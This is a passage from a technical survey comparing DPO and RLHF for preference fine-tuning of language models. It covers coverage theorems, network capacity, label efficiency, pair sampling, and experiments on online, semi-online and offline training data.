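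During RLHF training, a policy that produces C 75 per cent of the time would mostly generate C, and the drift penalty would push that rate back towards 2 per cent. The reward model helps less, because it was trained on the same pairs and its score for C is a guess. If it wrongly gave C a score of 12, the RLHF policy would produce C 18 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore limits the drift, but a label is still needed to find out that C is bad.

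### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. They assume that the recorded pairs come from the reference model, and measure coverage by how many times more often a policy produces a response than the reference model does. Global coverage requires a single limit for every possible policy, prompt and response:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

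Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's average true reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of DPO's implied reward on the reference model's responses. Under global coverage,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that any policy $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for its own implied reward $\hat r$. The true optimum $\pi^*$ can't beat it on that reward, so $\pi^*$ can be better only where $\hat r$ is wrong:

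$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r^*(y)-\hat r(y)\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[r^*(y)-\hat r(y)\big].$$

The errors that matter are those on responses from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, but the data limits only the errors on responses from the reference model. If neither policy produces any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as often as the reference model does, the typical error on their responses is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ times the typical error on the reference model's responses.

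Song and colleagues show that DPO needs this condition with an example of three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. They take a policy whose implied rewards for the other two are both slightly too low. If both are too low by 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$, those two responses together have probability $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5 per cent, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to the third. The divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so $J$ is minus infinity. Lowering both implied rewards equally doesn't change their difference, so the error doesn't change DPO's loss. Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, fails in the same way.

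RLHF needs less coverage than DPO. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best policy for those scores has a divergence from the reference model of at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues call this local coverage, a form of partial coverage, and prove the same kind of bound for RLHF with a constant that is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller. They concede that a reward model with unbounded scores could fail on the same three responses, but developers usually clip or normalise the scores.

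The constants are too large for the bounds to be informative about a real model. A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage always holds formally. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least one hundred-token response has a probability below $10^{-469}$, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ larger than $10^{469}$. An exact RLHF policy produces any given response at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as often as the reference model does. For scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is 485 million, which is far smaller than $10^{469}$ but still too large to be a useful guarantee.

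The penalty is also no longer infinite in a real model. Suppose the reference model gives the third response a probability of $10^{-40}$ instead of zero. The 9.5 per cent then adds about 8.5 to the divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.85 once multiplied by $\beta$. This is still a serious loss when rewards differ by about 1. So the theorems prove that DPO can fail in a way that RLHF can't, but they don't show how often this happens. They also assume that RLHF finds the exact optimum of its objective. A real run has to use noisy gradients to reach that optimum, so protection against this failure brings back some of the variance that DPO avoids.

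### Generalising to responses outside the data

A network may also get unseen responses right. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and that three responses have the features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. If the weights are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compares only the responses with rewards 1 and 5.5. From these comparisons alone, a model with the same two features can work out that the unseen response must be better still. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the best policy produces the unseen response 99 per cent of the time, and the response that labellers usually preferred falls from 33 per cent to about 1. (Song and colleagues print the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the unseen response the worst, but their argument needs them this way round.)

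In this example, lower probabilities for both recorded responses are a sign that training is working. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where the pairs used only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, even though it was in no pair, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. They then removed the features and used 500 unrelated responses, half of them in the data. DPO now raised the average probability of the unseen half, regardless of their rewards. That increase must depend on details of the set-up, because the unseen half would become slightly less likely with a separate score for each response, equal starting probabilities and plain gradient steps.

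Coverage in a real model therefore depends on which responses the network treats as similar, so the dataset alone isn't enough to determine it. For example, training on polite refusals may teach the model a lot about other refusals but nothing useful about computer code.

### Adding the drift penalty back

If unchecked drift is the problem, a developer could sample from the policy only to measure the drift, and keep the recorded pairs for everything else. Song and colleagues call this Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It minimises

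$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

At each update, the policy generates new responses to some of the prompts, and the developer compares their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The new responses need no labels or reward model. RLOO estimates the gradient of the penalty from two responses per prompt, so this part of the update has the sampling noise of a policy gradient.

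In the example with A, B and C, a very small $\lambda$ selects the policy closest to the reference model among those with the lowest DPO loss. C's probability then ends at 2.2 per cent instead of 75. HyPO can't reduce it to 0.0001 per cent, because no label marks C as bad.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, with three seeds for each method. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 42.2 per cent to 46.4 and lowered the divergence from the reference model from 44.9 to 27.1. For one with 2.8 billion, it raised the win rate from 44.4 per cent to 50.5 and lowered the divergence from 69.0 to 49.0. DPO's 69.0 is more than 1.3 per token, which is large for a method whose loss comes from an objective that penalises divergence. HyPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO did when they trained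 for five passes through the data instead of one.

They also trained Llama 3 8B for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0 per cent before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. That version of HyPO also penalised long responses, so the drift penalty may not account for all of the improvement over DPO. Sampling also made training slower. Chat training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO, and the summary runs took 4 to 5 hours instead of 1 to 2.

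HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below PPO's. Song and colleagues think this hints that their theory leaves out part of what online RLHF does, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

### When a network can't represent the answer

Even with perfect coverage, the two methods can produce different policies if a network is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares them with unlimited labels and exact optimisation, which removes both gradient variance and estimator variance. Any remaining difference depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the best policy.

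| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy network can't** | RLHF reaches the best policy available, DPO may not | Either can win |

Shi and colleagues again use three responses for the case where the policy network is too weak. A and B each have reward 1, C has reward 0, $\beta=0.1$, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The network's score for C always lies halfway between its scores for A and B. Comparisons of A with C therefore raise A's score and lower B's, while comparisons of B with C do the reverse, and the two effects cancel. However many labels DPO has, it stays at one third for each response, with $J=0.67$. RLHF is given the reward and looks for the best policy the network can represent.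 That policy almost always produces A, so B is rare but so is C, and $J=0.89$. An unrestricted network would split its answers between A and B and reach $J=0.96$.

If the reward model has this limitation but the policy network doesn't, the reward model's best fit gives all three responses the same score. RLHF then keeps the policy at the reference model, at 0.67, while DPO fits the comparisons directly and reaches 0.96. This is the clearest case in which DPO benefits from having no reward model.

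Shi and colleagues prove that, with a weak policy network, online DPO in some settings ends at the same policy as ordinary DPO and performs worse than RLHF, even with the specially designed sampler described below. In the example with the weak policy network, however, new pairs can move the policy away from equal probabilities. If the policy leans slightly towards A, it generates more comparisons of A with C than of B with C, and training on those pushes it further towards A. With these rewards, it ends close to the RLHF policy. Sampling noise would even help here, because without it the policy would stay exactly balanced.

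When the reward model and the policy are both too limited, the outcome depends on which rewards each can represent. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy can imply, RLHF and ordinary DPO reach the same policy, and online DPO can beat both. Online DPO trains the policy on responses it currently produces, whereas the reward model learned from the reference model's responses. Online DPO also gets new labels in this comparison, so part of its advantage comes from extra information. Shi and colleagues show that either RLHF or DPO can do better when one network can represent everything the other can and more.

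They argue that weak policies are the more common problem, because a policy has more to learn than a reward model. A policy has to choose the first token before the rest of the response exists, so its probabilities must reflect how good the likely continuations are, while a reward model only has to score a finished response. Developers have used reward models much smaller than the policy, such as one with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion.

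Shi and colleagues ran small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when RLHF had the true reward and they froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. They also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model, although DPO also won when PPO had the true reward.

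### When labels are limited

Developers have a limited number of labels, and Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which DPO needs many more of them than a reward model does. The policy and the reward model can both represent the right answer in this task, so the difference comes from estimator variance.

Each response has two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, and its reward is $r_1(a)+r_2(a,b)$. The model describes the first token by $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect $r_1$. A reward model therefore has to find only $k$ weights that aren't zero. The policy's preference for a first token has to reflect

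$$q^*(a)=r_1(a)+\beta\log\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{r_2(a,b)/\beta}.$$

The added term is the soft value of the continuations. It depends on what the reference model tends to write after $a$, and in this construction it involves all $d$ features. DPO therefore can't use the simple structure of the reward and has to estimate $d$ weights instead of $k$.

With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, DPO's average squared error in the reward differences is at least of order $d/n$. If only $k$ of the features matter, a reward model fitted using that fact has an error of at most order $k\log d/n$. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features matter and the dataset has a million comparisons. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is then at least 0.001 and the reward model's is at most about 0.00007, roughly 14 times smaller.

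Fitting this reward model requires checking every possible set of 10 features, of which there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Its guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.008 in the example, which is worse than DPO's. Changing the number of comparisons doesn't help, because the lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the practical method's guarantee is always weaker. The method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO.

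The advantage also shrinks when more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite work in which a good reward model used between 4 and 8 per cent of its features. At 5 per cent, or 50 features in the example, the factor of 14 falls to about 3, and unknown constants could cancel an advantage of that size.

The construction also gives the method the weights for the second token and uses fixed features, and the theorem doesn't extend directly to three tokens. The errors are measured on the pairs in the dataset. In this example, the proven bounds on the quality of the finished policy separate the two methods only between roughly 1 and 14 million comparisons. Shi and colleagues find no difference in the number of labels needed if the model scores each response as a whole, with one set of features, instead of token by token.

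The predicted pattern did appear in real data. When GPT-2 models were trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about which answer was safer or better, a separate reward model judged new pairs more accurately than DPO's implied reward, especially with fewer comparisons. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the separate model did better because the reward had few relevant features.

### When judging is easier than generating

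A reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, and passing them through another network can only lose information, so it may seem odd that a reward model could help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) first showed that RLHF and DPO do equally well if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. They hypothesized that RLHF does better when the true reward is simpler than the best policy. A simple reward takes fewer labels to learn, and learning it first narrows the candidates to policies that are best for some simple reward. Shi and colleagues set out to support this hypothesis with their construction.

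In sudoku, for example, checking a finished grid takes only a short rule about rows, columns and boxes, while filling in an empty one takes search. A reward model could learn the rule from a modest number of comparisons between finished grids, and the developer could then train a policy against it on as many puzzles as the available compute allows. With DPO, the policy would have to learn how to solve the puzzles directly from the comparisons.

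On this account, generated responses are valuable because training on them turns an ability to judge responses well into an ability to write them well, without new human labels. Gradient noise is a separate issue that affects how many responses this takes. The account also implies that the advantage should shrink when judging is no easier than generating. This might be true of questions with one-word answers, because a model that can recognise the right word can usually also produce it.

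According to Shi and colleagues, the experiments of Swamy and colleagues support the hypothesis. In one, which used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a policy network that was too weak, but other explanations are possible. A simple reward can also be wrong. For example, a reward model that scores longer answers higher is easy to fit to many datasets, and a policy trained against it will write longer answers.

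### Which responses to compare

Fresh pairs can also differ in how useful they are. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, start from a mismatch between DPO's gradient and the gradient of the true objective $J$. For two responses, let $\Delta r^*$ be the true difference in reward and $\Delta\hat r$ the difference that the policy implies. The gradient of $J$ weights the pair by $\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r$. DPO's average gradient weights it by

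$$\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\;\approx\;\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)\,\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r\big).$$

The factor $\sigma'$ is 0.25 when the policy implies no difference and 0.045 when it implies a difference of 3. DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already separates clearly, even if the size of the difference is badly wrong.

One can make up for this by generating such pairs more often, in proportion to $1/\sigma'$. Since

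$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(u)}=2+e^{u}+e^{-u},$$

a mixture of two kinds of pair has exactly the right proportions. For some pairs, both responses come from the current policy. For the others, one comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates what it has learned so far, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{\hat r}$, and one from a version that partly undoes it, proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{-\hat r}$. Feng and colleagues prove that DPO's average gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of $J$, apart from an error that is small when the implied rewards are nearly right. They also claim a statistical benefit, which is lower estimator variance in the directions that affect $J$ most.

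Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version on Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward model in place of human labellers. The simplified version reached a higher reward at a lower divergence than other ways of choosing pairs. When they collected new pairs after each pass through the data, this version saved more than 40 per cent of the labels and computation.

Shi and colleagues calculated how large the error can get. If all rewards lie within a range of 1 and the implied differences are wrong by at most 0.1, the weight on each pair is off by no more than about 5 per cent. With a range of 4 and errors of up to 1, the upper limit is over 1,400 per cent, which is too loose to be useful. In their experiments, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew when they scaled up the rewards.

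The method helps little in a fully offline run, because it depends on what the policy has learned. Before training starts, the exaggerated and reversed versions of the policy are both identical to the reference model, so sampling both responses from the reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, is already the right choice for the first update. It becomes a worse choice as the policy changes.

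### Does the reference model have to be good?

One recent paper adds a further condition. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods have the same objective only if the best RLHF policy makes each preferred response more likely than the dispreferred one. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

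Some researchers argue that if the reference model favours the worse response too strongly, DPO can improve on the reference model and still end with a policy that favours that response.

The condition describes a real limit, but the limit applies equally to RLHF. Suppose the reference model makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, the rewards differ by 1 and $\beta=1$. The best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, so the worse one remains 37 times as likely. With enough Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss is lowest at the same odds. This follows from Yang and colleagues' starting equations and agrees with Shi and colleagues' proof that both methods reach the best policy when both networks can represent it. At $\beta=0.1$, both methods would make the better response about 220 times as likely as the worse one. A developer who is unhappy with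 the result at $\beta=1$ has penalized drift too heavily for such a poor reference model.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient fades before the policy has corrected the reference model's mistake. The weight on each pair starts at one half, however wrong the reference model is. By the time the two responses in the example are equally likely, the weight is still 0.39 at $\beta=0.1$, but only 0.01 at $\beta=1$. Slow training is therefore a plausible problem when $\beta$ is high, though at $\beta=1$ the policy that scores better on the RLHF objective is still well short of making the two responses equally likely.

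Their remedy adds a margin to the DPO loss, which makes the policy separate the two responses further, especially when the reference model assigns both a low probability. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6 per cent, compared with 25.1 for DPO, and the win rate on Arena-Hard was 32.6, compared with 28.9. The margin comes from a changed RLHF objective that directly rewards the policy for favouring the preferred responses. The better scores may show that this objective is more useful, but they aren't evidence that DPO and ordinary RLHF have different optima.

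### Checking the conditions

A developer can check some of these conditions, although often only by generating text. A few hundred responses from the trained policy are enough to estimate its divergence from the reference model and see whether it now produces content that the dataset never included. This takes far less compute than sampling at every update, and it would have revealed the drift in Song and colleagues' summarization experiments.

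| Condition for DPO to match RLHF | What can happen without it | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs cover what the policy comes to produce, directly or through similar responses | The policy drifts towards responses that no label has judged | Partly, by sampling from the trained policy and measuring its divergence |
| The policy network can represent the best policy | DPO can miss the best policy available, even with unlimited labels | Not directly, though a clear gain from a larger network is a warning |
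| The reward model can represent the true reward | RLHF can end up worse than DPO | Partly, with new comparisons, but only for responses like those it judges |
| There are enough labels for the policy as well as for a reward model | DPO has higher estimator variance | Yes, by training on several samples of the data and comparing the results |
| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | No set of rewards fits the preferences, and the result depends on which pairs are in the data | Partly, by collecting repeated labels and looking for cycles |

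## Experiments that change only where the responses come from

DPO and PPO differ in their loss and source of labels as well as in where their responses come from, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the effect of fresh responses. Li and Khashabi (2025) note in *SIMPLEMIX* that studies of on-policy data contradict one another, and that some changed the algorithm along with the data.

Other comparisons keep the loss the same, but they differ in what else they hold constant:

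| Comparison | Loss | Labels | Difference in the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO | Different | Different | Different source |
| Offline and online DPO | Same | Sometimes from different judges | Old or new version of the policy |
| DPO on a model's own pairs and on other models' pairs | Same | Usually from one judge | Different author, but both fixed before training |
| A saved online run, in order and shuffled | Same | Same | Order only |

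### One loss, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the squared loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO):

$$\Big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At their usual setting of $\beta=0.1$, this pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards 5. At that value, the odds of the preferred response against the other are 148 times what they were before training, and the loss penalizes higher odds. (The main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but only the appendix's form, used above, makes a larger $\beta$ a stronger restraint.) They expect DPO to behave similarly because earlier work found similar results for the two losses.

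A preference model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of human judges, labelled the response pairs in four public datasets covering summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and side-by-side chatbot comparisons. In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, first learned from the same pairs, then labelled two new responses to each prompt at every update. Online training therefore used no information from the 11-billion-parameter model beyond its labels on the original pairs.

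The large preference model also scored the finished policies by comparing their responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. Tang and colleagues plotted each win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy can score higher just by moving further from it. Online and offline training both improved the win rate at first and then made it worse, as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. At a given divergence the online policies generally did better, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest for summarisation and helpful dialogue. Uneven tuning can't easily explain the lead, since the offline results pooled several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used one set of values that earlier work had tuned on summarisation.

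### Five explanations for the gap

Online training might outperform offline training because its data covers a wider range of responses. Those responses come from thousands of successive versions of the policy, while an offline dataset contains a single set of older responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved everything an online run generated, 4,000 batches of 32 pairs, and used it as a dataset for offline training.

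If the batches stay in their original order, the offline run repeats the online one, because it starts from the same weights and takes the same steps. In practice the training statistics agreed to within about 0.1 per cent at first and then drifted slowly apart, apparently because of hardware rounding. The final policies did about equally well. The replay generated no text, yet its gradients were the same as the online run's, so reading responses from a file doesn't in itself make gradients less noisy. Ordinary offline training has different gradients because its file contains different responses.

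Tang and colleagues then shuffled the saved batches, so that the policy trained on the same prompts, responses and labels in random order. On three of the four datasets this was little better than ordinary offline training, but on the chatbot comparisons it came close to the online result. Wider coverage alone therefore explains little of the gap in most cases. It seems to matter that the policy trains on a response at about the time it would have written it. By update 3,000, for example, a policy may no longer make a mistake that was common in the early batches, but with shuffled data it would still be training on that mistake. Performance fell only with heavy shuffling, so the timing doesn't have to be exact.

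Poor data was another possible explanation, since weaker policies had written the original pairs. Tang and colleagues used the fully trained online policy to write both responses in every pair, labeled the pairs with the large preference model, and trained a new policy offline on them for up to 20,000 steps. The new policy ended only slightly better than the starting model and far behind the policy that had written its data. They suspect the excellent responses covered too narrow a range. A comparison of two excellent summaries provides little evidence about the mediocre ones the starting model usually writes.

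In further datasets, closeness to the starting model also helped more than the quality of the responses or the contrast between them. Pairing a response from update 800 with one from update 4,000 gave a larger difference in quality but didn't help. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from update 800 worked much better. The original pairs were also hard to beat, and they resembled the starting model's output because that model had learned to imitate them.

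A third possibility was that offline policies are poor at classifying which response in a pair is better. The small preference model did classify pairs better than the offline policies, which reached 60 to 70 per cent accuracy on the original dataset. But the online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones even though their accuracy was around or below 50 per cent, which is chance level. An online policy never trains on a fixed set of pairs for long enough to become good at classifying them. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. A policy can classify well and still write bad responses because accuracy depends only on the two responses in each recorded pair. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the policy that produced the bad response C 75 per cent of the time would classify every pair of A and B correctly.

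The fourth possible explanation was that the loss contrasts two responses. To test it, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response. Online training still did better, except on the chatbot comparisons, where there was little difference. With this loss, however, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage could explain the gap. The reason offline training falls behind may therefore depend on the loss. Tang and colleagues also remark that contrasting two responses reduces variance, a benefit that online and offline training share.

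The gap between online and offline training might close as models grow. On two of the three tasks tested, policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters came closer to the online result when they trained on shuffled online data. With ordinary offline data, the gap narrowed much more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would ever close. The larger policies also used smaller batches and fewer steps, so size wasn't the only difference. None of the models was among the best of 2024, when the experiments appeared.

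### How old the responses can be

If a little shuffling is harmless, training may not require new responses at every update. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One copy of the model generated responses while another trained, and the generating copy received the latest weights only after a set number of updates. In offline training, the generating copy kept its starting weights throughout.

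On maths problems, a program checked the answers, and each pair joined a randomly chosen correct response with an incorrect one. On ordinary chatbot requests, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair joined the best with the worst. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and win rates in per cent with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted) | Arena-Hard |
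|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | too unstable | too unstable |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | not tested | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO. On AlpacaEval, updating the response-generating model's weights every ten training updates closed 95 per cent of the gap between offline and online DPO. AlpacaEval scores were lower with GPT-4o as the judge, but the gap was still large, with offline DPO scoring 39.4 and online DPO 62.8. GRPO and online DPO were close overall, though GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. So whether the responses were old or new mattered more than whether training used DPO or a policy gradient.

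The chat runs isolate the age of the responses better than the maths runs. On maths, the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model whenever they updated the copy of the model that generated responses, while the offline run kept its reference fixed. Updating the reference lets the model drift further from where it started. If the best policy for each reference has 2.7 times that reference's odds of a good response, training against three successive references could raise the odds to about 20 times their starting value. This may explain some of the five-point gap on Math500. On chat, every DPO run kept the original reference and used the same $\beta$ and learning rate.

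Even the chat comparison doesn't control for how far each policy diverged from the starting model, whereas Tang and colleagues did. The online policies may have scored higher partly because they had moved further. The reward model also favoured long responses, and lengths tended to grow in the online and semi-online runs. To limit this effect, Lanchantin and colleagues chose their final checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward.

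The number of updates is only a rough measure of a response's age. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 updates made about three passes through the prompts. The maths runs drew batches of 64 from a pool of more than 200,000 problems, so 100 updates covered only a small fraction of the pool. How far the policy moves between refreshes depends on the learning rate and the task, and probably matters more than the number of updates.

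When training tolerates slightly old responses, it can run at the same time as generation, which is called asynchronous training. Suppose generating a batch and training on it each take a minute. Fully online training needs two minutes per update, because each step has to wait for the other. If one copy of the model generates the next batch while the trainer works on the current one, an update takes one minute and the responses are one update old. Lanchantin and colleagues expect asynchronous training to help most with large models, which need a lot of compute to generate responses, and with agents whose tasks take a long time, but they don't report how much time it saved.

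DPO suits this arrangement because its loss works the same way regardless of where the responses came from. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO strictly online because GRPO gives every token the whole response's advantage, and the proof behind PPO's importance weights doesn't cover that case.

New responses also need new labels, and people can't supply them at every update. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), by Shangmin Guo and colleagues, uses another model instead. As Li and Khashabi describe the method, a stronger language model judges pairs of responses from the current policy, which then trains on the DPO loss. A stronger judge can add information that the original dataset didn't have, so if such a method beats offline DPO, the improvement may come from the judge. By contrast, the only judge in the online runs of Tang and colleagues was a model trained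 on the offline pairs. To avoid the cost of a judge in the training loop, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proposes generating and labeling a batch of the model's own responses before training and mixing them with an existing dataset.

### Where the good responses lie

Fresh responses don't help equally on every task. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the age of the responses on tasks where they knew which responses were best. The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time, and they trained it on these in groups of 64, using each response once. With 256, the last of the four updates used responses generated three updates earlier. Every update averaged over 64 responses, so the amount of averaging can't explain the differences in results.

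In one task, the best response was the shortest, which the starting model rarely produced. PPO learned faster with fresher responses and ended with a higher true reward. In another, the best response was of average length for the dataset, which the starting model produced often, and freshness made almost no difference. Also skewing the preference data towards short responses that the starting model seldom wrote increased the advantage of freshness. Plain REINFORCE showed broadly the same pattern. It also reached a higher reward with fresher responses on a more realistic task, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions.

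This seems to conflict with the maths results of Lanchantin and colleagues, where responses up to 100 updates old did no harm. The policies may have changed at different speeds, and the losses differed. A policy whose best responses are already fairly likely would also gain less from fresh responses.

Tajwar and colleagues found that using responses several times is less risky than using stale ones once. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, which they attribute to PPO's limit on how much old responses can affect the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues found this limit unnecessary when each batch was fresh. Imitating the best of several sampled responses has no such limit, and with that method two passes helped but many more hurt performance.

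They also looked at what they call a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of bad responses. DPO and policy gradients with a baseline have one, but imitation of preferred responses only raises the probability of good ones. On fixed data, DPO moved the policy much further towards short responses than imitation did. It also gave larger gains on two realistic preference datasets. When the best responses were already common, DPO and imitation did equally well.

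On the length tasks, DPO with fresh pairs learned faster than both ordinary DPO and PPO and reached a better policy, except when the best responses were common from the start. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to sampling, which supplies relevant responses, and to the contrast between those responses, which gives a "stronger, low-variance learning signal". They didn't measure that variance, but if they are right, the low variance comes from DPO's loss, and a developer can get it while sampling from the model at every update.

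### When other models' responses do as well

Several studies have used DPO to train models on either their own responses or other models' responses, and compared the results. These studies describe the model's own responses as on-policy, but both sets of responses were generated before training, so both are offline. The comparisons show whose responses work better for DPO, but provide only indirect evidence about whether training should include sampling.

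Li and Khashabi trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on two datasets, comparing pairs of the model's own responses with an equal number of pairs from other models. AlpacaEval win rates differed by no more than a point in all four comparisons. For the instruction-tuned model, however, the difference varied by task. Training on its own responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher on maths and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Each category is only part of the benchmark, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

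A half-and-half mixture of the two sources beat the better source alone by 1.5 to 5.9 points with the same number of pairs. This gain was larger than the difference between the two sources, and it required sampling from the model only once. The mixture also beat HyPO, Song and colleagues' method, which samples during training to measure drift. Li and Khashabi suggest that the other models' responses add variety.

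The best source may also change as a model improves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO on three models. In each round they used either existing responses from other models or new ones from the current policy, and one preference model labelled everything. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Pairs used | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
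|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then existing | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 always gained more from its own responses than from existing ones. Zephyr, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, gained more than twice as much from existing responses in the first round. After that round it gained much more from its own, and training on existing responses first and its own second gave by far its best result. Phi-2 did worse with its own responses throughout, but its scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. A win rate near 5 per cent on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and DPO barely improved the model whichever data it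 used.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses in an early stage of preference training and good ones in a later stage. The results in *InCo-DPO* (2025) are consistent with this. A Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning learned more from the responses of Qwen2.5 72B, which scored much higher, than from its own. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models learned more from their own responses.

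A plausible reason, given in Zhao and colleagues' survey, is that other models' responses can contain behaviour that the policy doesn't yet produce reliably, while its own responses let training correct what it already does. A single batch of responses from a weak model contains few examples of better behaviour. Continual sampling can overcome this gradually, because each improvement makes slightly better responses likely enough to appear in the next batch. This may be why Tajwar and colleagues found sampling most useful where the best responses were rare at the start, while Zephyr did poorly with one batch of its own responses.

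The evidence isn't all consistent. Li and Khashabi found that changing where the responses came from made almost no overall difference for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model, whereas Sun and colleagues found a large difference for its predecessor. Both studies took prompts from the same dataset but used different models to label the pairs, which may explain the disagreement.

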